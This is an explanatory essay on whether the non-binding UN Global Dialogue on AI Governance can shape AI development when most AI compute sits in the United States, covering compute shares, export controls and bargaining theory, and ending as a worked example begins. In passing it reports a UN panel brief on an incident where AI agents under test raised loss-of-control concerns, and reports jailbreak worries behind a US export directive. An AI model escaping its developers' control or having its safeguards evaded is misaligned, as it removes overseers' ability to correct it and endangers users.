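# Can a non-binding international dialogue influence AI development when most of the compute is in the United States?

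## What is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and what can it decide?

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. All 193 UN member states can take part on equal terms, and the Dialogue's conclusions are not binding. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

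The Dialogue includes 193 governments, but companies in just one of those countries, the United States, do most of the AI development. Training and running AI models takes compute, which means computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the compute in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which 40 experts wrote to inform the Dialogue. Frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, come from a handful of companies, almost all of them American or Chinese.

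### What the founding resolution allows

UN members promised to create the Dialogue, and a scientific panel to supply it with evidence, in the Global Digital Compact. The Compact is a set of commitments on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024 as part of a larger declaration, the Pact for the Future. The General Assembly passed the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, is four pages long, and the Dialogue has only the powers it sets out.

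Its purpose is to be "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", and to hold open and inclusive discussions, so that AI helps with the UN's development goals and narrows digital divides. Seven subjects follow:

- safe, secure and trustworthy systems
- gaps in capacity between countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
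- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The Dialogue can discuss a wide range of topics, but nothing in its mandate lets it set standards, inspect data centres or ask companies for documents. Military AI is outside the scope of both the Dialogue and the panel.

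The resolution provides for two kinds of output, session summaries and common understandings among governments. Each session has two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and draft a summary afterwards. The co-chairs of the 2027 session also hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Those understandings then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

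The Dialogue has no dedicated budget. The Secretary-General has to find staff "within existing resources and mandates", and the rest depends on donations from states, companies and foundations. These donations have to be public.

The Dialogue is to meet annually for at most two days, alongside another UN conference, but the resolution names a place only for 2026 and 2027. Under its last paragraph, the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, noticed that the panel has a three-year remit while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. A government or company that dislikes where the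 Dialogue is heading can, for now, wait to see whether it continues.

### Two days in Geneva

The Geneva session had a plenary for each of four thematic "clusters": the opportunities and implications of AI; bridging AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight. Ministers and other heads of delegation read out national statements. A final plenary, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", brought together the results of the thematic sessions.

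Attendance figures vary by source. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also gives 4,200, but from more than 170 countries. One set of figures may count registrations and the other people in the room, though that is a guess. On any of these counts, between twenty and thirty states sent no delegation.

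The organisers had spent the previous six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the opening-day press release from the UN's agency for digital technologies, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the compute, skills and institutions they lack. Most other groups put safety first. Ranking safety lower does not mean that governments oppose it, but they are the only participants able to make law, so their priorities are a reason to doubt that the Dialogue will restrain frontier developers.

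The recurring theme in the delegations' statements was access to AI, together with the ability to govern it. Lawyers at EJIL: Talk! who read the statements thought this theme might yield actual commitments. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, but the lawyers found no mention of human rights in the statements from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Many delegations called for some coordination of rules, but they said little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security.

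The UN also has its own help to offer on access, though it is not very well organized. On the second day, UN agencies presented a directory of the AI help they offer countries. An official from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 of them involved more than one entity.

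### The co-chairs' summary, and what New York has to add

The formal result came out on 8 September 2026. It is an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, on how the process went and where it should go next. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's technology office:

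1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, and the protection of children matters in particular.
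4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to convene.

Few people would object to these. Safety was one of the four clusters and the top priority of most groups outside government, but it is not a separate area of convergence and appears only as the word "risks" in the first item.

The summary has no legal force and does not even count as soft law, the term lawyers use for written international commitments, such as declarations and principles, that create no legal obligation. A declaration counts as soft law because states have agreed to it. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs draft the summary themselves and no state has to approve it, so a government that acts against it breaks no commitment.

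The "common understandings" due at the New York session on 3 and 4 May 2027 would be the Dialogue's first text agreed by governments, and so its first piece of soft law. The new co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. The resolution does not specify how long or detailed the understandings should be, or whether one objecting state can block them. In their summary, López and Tammsaar conceded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", a line that the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) highlights.

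Even a good text from the Dialogue would only be an input to the review of the Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue continues.

### The Scientific Panel

The Dialogue is paired with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two can come from any one country, and none can be UN employees. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the Panel. Each year the Panel must synthesise existing research in a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report and present it at the Dialogue. It can also publish shorter briefs between reports.

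The resolution refers to "existing research" and does not entitle the Panel to examine a company's models or files. The Panel's members acknowledge in their preliminary report that government experts mainly get the test data that developers choose to share. The UN's evidence on frontier models is therefore largely what the companies and outside researchers have already published.

The Panel released that report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The members also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and found that these rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

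The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because, according to Tanner and colleagues, advice would politicise the Panel's role as a source of evidence. The mandate already pointed away from recommendations. Yet most people would recognise a recommendation in the members' statement that existing forums are partial and ad hoc, that more sustained processes are needed, and that a UN platform is "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, states and scientists.

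The obvious comparison for the AI panel's design is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, and each cycle takes six to seven years. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, describes the tradeoff in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Too much government involvement damages a scientific body's credibility, but complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to them. Developing countries wanted a limited link between governments and the AI panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for influence. The resulting panel is fast and independent. Its independence kept governments from watering down its findings, but it also means that none has endorsed them.

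Oweke doubts that the Panel is independent of industry, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the Panel's attempt at neutrality is itself political, because the Panel defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, and leaves out the people who build them. This criticism of the definition is fair, but it is less fair to the report as a whole, in which the members state that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

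The Panel has since published between its annual reports. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes its first brief, published in September 2026, on an incident that summer involving AI agents under test at OpenAI. In the brief, a UN body criticised how a leading American developer works within months of the event, which the Dialogue cannot do because it meets for only two days a year.

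### Why a seat for everyone makes agreement harder

The Dialogue is one of several international efforts on AI governance. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has its Hiroshima AI Process; the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has its own work on AI governance; and Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted an AI summit. The UN also discusses AI in the Security Council, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed a high-level meeting in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

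The Dialogue brings in the countries that other forums leave out. The UN's trade and development body counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Including them gives the Dialogue legitimacy, meaning that others accept its right to speak or decide on a matter, whether or not it can enforce anything. Seven rich countries can write sensible rules for AI, but they will have trouble explaining why the other 186 UN members should follow them.

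The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusiveness that makes the process legitimate also makes agreement on content more difficult. If every government has to accept a text, each can remove the line it objects to most, leaving only what no government opposed. This has already happened once. Oweke recalls that governments could not agree on detailed principles for running the Panel and adopted a vague resolution because it was politically expedient.

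Universal membership also shifts what the dialogue is about. Most states use frontier models and have no prospect of building one soon, so they naturally came to Geneva to ask about access. As more of these states join, the discussion moves from what developers should refrain from doing to what everyone else should receive. Access may well be a just thing to discuss, but it is a separate question from how to govern frontier training.

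A small forum doesn't guarantee substance either. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7's digital ministers updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima process in May 2026, but the leaders' texts in June did not mention the process. Participants in the Brookings discussion had mixed but fairly warm opinions of Geneva. Several saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like an orchestra conductor.

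### Leverage over what?

The Dialogue can be legitimate without having leverage, which is the ability to make a state or company act differently from how it otherwise would have. If a company publishes a safety policy after Geneva that it was going to publish anyway, the Dialogue had no leverage over it. The answer also depends on what one hopes to influence, and three targets need separate treatment.

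The Dialogue's strongest claim to influence is over the **agenda**, meaning what governments treat as a problem and which facts they start from. Participants at Brookings credited the Panel's report with giving the UN an account of AI that went beyond capacity-building into safety and security. The Dialogue's influence is less clear in other cases, such as child protection. This was a prominent theme in Geneva, where António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. But G7 leaders had called for a safer digital space for minors three weeks earlier, with commitments on chatbots and AI-generated abuse material. The Geneva meeting therefore did not start that concern, though it may have brought it to more governments.

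The Dialogue could influence AI development through other states' laws. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the UN trade body, so many governments have yet to write their first rules and will look for models to copy. Common understandings from New York could serve as a template, and foreign developers would then have to meet the resulting rules to sell in those countries. This process is slow and depends on national parliaments and ministries that the Dialogue does not control. Five months after the first session, in Geneva, it is too early to expect a statute that can be traced to it.

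The Dialogue has no direct influence over frontier training. A few private firms decide whether to start a training run, how large to make it, and what tests the model has to pass before release. Most of these firms are under the jurisdiction of a government that sent working-level officials to Geneva. The Dialogue could affect their decisions only through those with direct influence over a developer, such as its own government, customers, suppliers or staff. Evidence of such an effect would be a company delaying a run, shrinking it or testing the model differently because of something governments agreed at the UN. None of the four areas of convergence from Geneva mentions frontier models.

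## How much of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and who controls it?

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and American companies own most of it. The latest estimate, from October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI.

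A single percentage for the US share of compute can mislead, because a chip in Norway may belong to a company in Seattle that rents it to a developer in Paris. The host country, the owner and the developer each have a different kind of power over the chip.

### Where the chips are

AI chips differ widely in performance, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides its peak number of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic that suits AI) by the H100's, then multiplies by the quantity of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute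 (yet)* (2026).

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share falls to about 10% when chips are weighted by peak speed, because many of its chips are weaker models. This comparison comes from 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the October estimate. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data.

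The 72% figure is based mainly on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so those records give a good idea of where the chips go next. The share is still rising. 何 reports that 78% of new AI compute went to the United States in the first half of 2026.

An older estimate counts clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together. In May 2025, Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China. The Scientific Panel's 75% is a similar count. Researchers can only include the clusters they know about. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who use the same data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Yet this lower bound is higher than the newer customs estimate. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the United States has bought many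 chips since May 2025, but the two methods also cover different sets of chips.

The US share is lower in estimates that count more than AI chips. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, cite an estimate from the market research firm Synergy Research Group that puts the US share of worldwide compute capacity at 54%. Ordinary cloud computing probably accounts for much of the difference. The chip-based figures are the relevant ones for frontier AI.

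These shares could change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that pace, about half of all the AI compute ever sold is less than nine months old. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents, equal to a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The American share therefore reflects recent buying, and it would shrink within a few years if American building slowed. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, call the lead fragile for similar reasons. They expect the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, but grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly constrain construction.

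### Who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and any computing they rent abroad.

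The 71% and 72% figures cover different sets of chips. The hyperscalers' share includes their data centres in other countries, while the share located in the United States includes chips owned by smaller cloud companies and by SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI.

The frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute five American developers were using in December 2025: 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. The estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true number could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

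Those medians add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents. Because new chips take months to install, perhaps only 16 million were running worldwide at the time, so the five developers probably used well under half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest likely goes to smaller developers, people running open models, and the systems that choose advertisements and videos for Meta and Google. Governing frontier training doesn't require governing those advertising systems, so the compute that matters most to the Global Dialogue is a minority of the total and is controlled by very few firms.

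| What Epoch AI counts | American share | Chinese share | Date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by country of destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | October 2026 |
| Performance of known clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% | May 2025 |
| AI compute by owner | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% | end of 2025 |
| AI compute by user | probably under half (five developers only) | no estimate | end of 2025 |

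A country's share of AI compute depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre near Oslo with 20,000 H100-equivalents, and a French developer rents all of it to train a model. The 20,000 count as Norwegian by location, American by owner and French by user. Norway can regulate the building and its power supply, and France can regulate the developer. But the US government can order the American owner to cut the developer off, and the developer may then lose its compute even if it has never used a machine in the United States.

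Data centers are becoming harder to assign to a single country. One of the largest planned sites in Epoch AI's data is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and several American companies are to help operate.

### Export licences

The US government does not own these machines. Its control comes from law, and the best-known part is the export licence. The Commerce Department lists the chips it considers sensitive, usually by performance, and a seller needs the department's permission to ship them to certain countries. The rules can also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip can therefore travel from Taiwan to China, never touch the United States, and still need a licence from Washington. (Taiwanese and other foreign suppliers have some power of their own here.)

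The US government restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China from 2019 and sales of AI chips from 2022, then tightened the rules in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which capped compute exports to most countries, including many that had no dispute with the United States. The Trump administration rescinded the framework, but other governments had learned that an American administration was prepared to limit their access to compute, and a later one could try again.

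Licences can also increase China's supply of chips. A recent Commerce Department rule allows some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, estimates that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in the year. A million H200s would roughly equal all the AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, again excluding smuggled chips. China's small share is therefore partly the result of US policy choices, and this one rule could nearly double it.

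Under the rule, sellers must certify that their exports to China will not reduce the supply of chips to customers in the United States, either by making them wait longer or by using up factory capacity. This condition gives American buyers priority and has little to do with security.

An export licence works best before the chip has left the country. Refusing a licence for the next shipment doesn't affect chips already running abroad. The government needs leverage over whoever operates those chips to control them.

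### American cloud companies abroad

The company that runs a data centre is very often American. Richardson and colleagues set out to measure how often, because earlier writers had suggested that governments could regulate AI developers through these companies.

Two states can have authority over the same data centre under international law. The territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens on its territory, and the nationality principle gives it authority over its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. A data centre in Kenya with an American operator therefore falls under both Kenyan and American authority. The United States and China already have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever the companies store it. An operator could also help its government by keeping records of who uses the chips, checking whether a developer keeps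 its promises, and refusing service to one that breaks the rules.

Richardson and colleagues searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, in 123 countries, with $360 billion in existing and planned investment. American companies operated only 18% of these projects but 48% of the investment value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, they operated 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all the projects and 5% of the value. Twenty-six countries had investment operated by American companies but none by Chinese companies, and eight had the reverse.

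These numbers are rough. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent boom, and included planned projects that may never be built. The numbers measure investment value rather than compute, which few projects disclose. No operator was identified for 53% of the projects, representing 36% of the value, so the true American share could be higher. Chinese projects are also hard to find.

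Even so, the review allows a rough estimate that the US government could have some legal claim over about 80% of the world's AI compute. If 72% of that compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, 18% is everywhere else, and American companies may operate about half of that 18%.

A legal claim is weaker than control. Richardson and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. An American order to shut off customers in Germany might break German law, and the company would have to choose which government to obey. Still, a country that builds "sovereign" data centres and hires an American company to run them is less independent than it may think.

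### Orders to developers

The US government can also deal directly with the companies that make the models. It did so twice within two weeks in June 2026, in very different ways.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is mostly about defending American computer systems. It treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

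Section 3, on frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how capable models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Under the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

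Ten days later, the government took a frontier model away from its users.

On 12 June it sent Anthropic an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5, then the company's most powerful model, and the related Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including some of its own employees. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company then disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. It did so because it could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time, according to GovCon Wire, a news site for government contractors.

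The government cited national security. Press reports attributed the decision to worries about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The legal basis was export control law, which also covers chips. That law has long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which would explain why the directive covered foreign nationals living there. It is less clear which provision the government relied on to treat access to a hosted model as an export. Greenberg Traurig regards the step as an escalation in the use of export controls.

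The government lifted the hold in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 back for selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, eighteen days after imposing them. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models.

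The executive order had made early access voluntary. It remained voluntary in law, but Anthropic offered more of it while the government was blocking its best product, and other developers will have noticed. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, so it does not prevent officials from using older powers to get a similar result.

The Fable case is strong evidence that the US government can withdraw a frontier model worldwide within a day. Customers abroad lost a service through a decision their own governments had no formal part in, and no UN text could have restored it. But the directive concerned access to finished models. It did not order Anthropic to stop training, and the case does not show that the government could use export law to do that.

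### What gets past the controls

Smuggling is the most direct gap in American control over AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from chips diverted out of the legal supply chain and from chips resold in China. The first estimate starts from allegations of diversion in 2024 and 2025 and corrects for false reports and for cases nobody caught. The second starts from the number of sellers in China and how much they handle. The two ranges overlap substantially, which is reassuring, but both rest on evidence that the people involved try to hide.

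China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz says smuggling could explain the roughly $3 billion gap.

The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China, so smuggling matters a great deal to Chinese developers. It matters much less to the global balance, because 660,000 is about 3% of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then. Even the top of the range is a little less than OpenAI alone was probably using. Some chips get past the controls, but the controls have still kept most of them out.

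Chinese factories have not filled the gap either. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Export controls are one cause. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, also mentions money: Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

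The most serious gap is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run. The Fable directive worked because Anthropic controlled the servers the model ran on and could switch it off. Once thousands of people have copied an open-weight model, nobody can switch it off.

Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's are not too far behind closed models in quality, according to Epoch AI. Chan estimates that China's top models are several months or more behind the best American ones. A foreign customer who loses access to an American model can therefore switch to a Chinese one that is somewhat less advanced. If the US government holds back an American model because of its capabilities, a similar one may be free to download within months.

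*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the concentration of compute matters even if a country with a tenth of the world's compute can still make models that are not too far behind. By Parrack's figures, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and he considers this a more important advantage than a few months' lead in research. More compute lets a country run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and then put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. Parrack expects the advantage to grow as AI improves, because compute will increasingly substitute for people.

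The two positions are compatible because benchmark scores measure how good the best model is, while compute limits how many copies of it can run at once. Open-weight models spread access to near-frontier abilities, which reduces the US government's power to deny that access. But they do not give a country with few chips the means to run them on a national scale or to train their successors.

### What the companies decide

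The American control described so far is control by the government, but private companies make most decisions about compute. The government can refuse an export, order a company to cut off foreigners, and bargain for early access. Companies decide what to train, and the way power is divided among them does not follow national lines.

The owners of the data centres decide who gets the chips and at what price. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so they depend on companies that are also their competitors. Google, for example, supplies compute to Anthropic and owns Google DeepMind. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX has its own frontier lab, which could have used those chips.

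In principle, a cloud company could make safety tests a condition of renting its chips, but a company that did this alone would risk losing customers. OpenAI, for example, already has contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, and can move some of its work among them. The condition would be much harder to avoid if every hyperscaler that rents out chips (all of the five except Meta) set it, but these companies earn money from the rentals and have little reason to turn away their best customers.

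The developers make the decisions that most directly affect the risk, and their bargaining position is getting stronger because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples. They would then have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. That growth may well be unsustainable, since it would need enormous amounts of money and chips, but for now compute is shifting towards the companies that train frontier models.

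The owners and developers together are eight American companies: the five hyperscalers, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Any of the developers among them could delay a training run or add a test tomorrow without a change in the law or permission from the White House. The US government can compel all of them to act at once. It has shown that it can do this for a finished model, but Executive Order 14409 gives it no such authority over training, and Congress would probably have to provide it.

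## Why would the state that holds the compute accept limits from a universal forum?

A government signs an agreement when it expects to do better than it would by acting alone or with partners of its choice. The United States has unusually good alternatives on AI because it already has most of the compute and can choose whom to deal with. A universal deal therefore has to be better for the United States than its best alternative, which might be an agreement with China alone.

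Political scientists developed most of the theory of such bargains by studying fisheries, trade and telecommunications, long before AI governance became an issue. Most of it suggests that the Global Dialogue is unlikely to produce such a bargain.

### The least willing party

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal drew a rule he called the "law of the least ambitious program" from the management of North-East Atlantic fisheries. If an agreement needs the consent of every significant party, and each judges it only on its own merits, they will adopt only what the least enthusiastic party accepts. Suppose three countries share a fishing ground and want to cut the catch by 50%, 30% and 5% respectively. They will cut it by 5%, because the third country can refuse anything larger and carry on fishing.

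Underdal narrowed the law in 1998 by limiting the practical veto to "pivotal" parties, the ones an agreement cannot do without. Hovi and Sprinz (2006) point out in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that even a superpower is not always pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect after the United States had repudiated it. An agreement on compute could also take effect without the United States, but it would cover at most 28% of the world's AI compute. The United States is therefore pivotal on this subject, whatever voting rule the New York session adopts.

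Governments can sometimes get a reluctant one to compromise. In the 1980s Britain was the least willing member of the European Community on a directive to limit pollution from large combustion plants. The other governments isolated Britain by compensating its former allies, and it eventually made concessions. The same tactic seems unlikely to work on the United States. It was already alone in opposing the Dialogue when the UN launched it in September 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Britain also had a reason to compromise, because it had a great deal of other business with the governments it was holding up and would meet them again the following month.

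### Who picks the terms, and who picks the forum

Underdal's law concerns how much states agree to, but they also have to settle who gains most from the agreement. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. Stephen Krasner, a political scientist, studied broadcasting, telecommunications, the radio spectrum and satellite imaging. He found that the governments in these cases mostly disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, and that their relative power explains where they ended up.

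States created common rules for dividing up the radio spectrum, where no state could get what it wanted alone, but none for satellite imaging, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on principles. The technology helps to explain the difference. Two countries that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other's signals, so even the stronger one needs an agreement, whereas a country with a satellite can photograph its neighbour without its consent.

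A company in Texas can currently train a frontier model whatever the government of Kenya thinks. But if AI systems running in weaker states could do serious damage in the United States, the US government would need those states' cooperation.

In Krasner's account, every state that signs gets some benefit, though the strong get more. Lloyd Gruber argued that states sometimes join institutions that leave them worse off than before. When a few large economies set up a bloc, outsiders can join or stay out, but they cannot return to the situation that existed before it. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), compares this to a robbery. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint prefers losing his money to losing his life, but he would rather not have been robbed.

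Gruber's best-known case is NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. Gruber (1999) argues in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* that the Mexican and Canadian governments "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the agreement but joined, without being bullied, because they feared being left behind. The history is open to dispute, since Moe counts Canada among the bloc's founders and only Mexico as reluctant. He concedes that each country's expected gains are difficult to calculate.

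The US government could do something similar with AI by offering chips and models only to countries that accept American standards. CSIS describes a policy close to this, a July 2025 executive order that aims for other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models together. A government that would have preferred UN rules might still take the offer, and it would then have less reason to press for them.

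Great powers can also change the venue. Weak states can block decisions at universal bodies, as Daniel Drezner wrote in Cato Unbound (2007), an online magazine, but this rarely affects the outcome because the powerful can take the matter elsewhere. He gave several examples:

- When the UN's telecommunications agency looked like an obstacle on internet governance, the United States and the European Union used a new private body, ICANN, instead.
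- They set financial standards in a small club, the Financial Stability Forum, because consensus made the larger institutions hard to manage.
- Developing countries won an exception to drug patent rules at the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the United States then signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent terms.

Drezner concluded that agreement among the great powers is necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. Without it, countries may split into blocs, as they did over genetically modified crops, where some followed American rules and others European ones.

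Drezner measured power by market size, so his great powers were the United States and the European Union. Market size still seems the right measure for rules about which models companies may sell, but compute is the better measure for limits on training. The EU has little compute, so by that measure the great powers are the United States and China.

Drezner's critics thought he took states' interests too much for granted. Ann Florini, whose reply is summarised in Cato Unbound's *How Global Should Government Be* (2007), argued that globalisation changes how governments define their interests, and that small states and campaigners did shape the patent rules. Drezner thought their victory was short-lived. If Florini is right, a forum may change how much the United States wants a deal, even if it cannot offer a better one.

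### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the choice easier to follow. They are illustrative, apart from the compute shares, which follow the October 2026 estimate.

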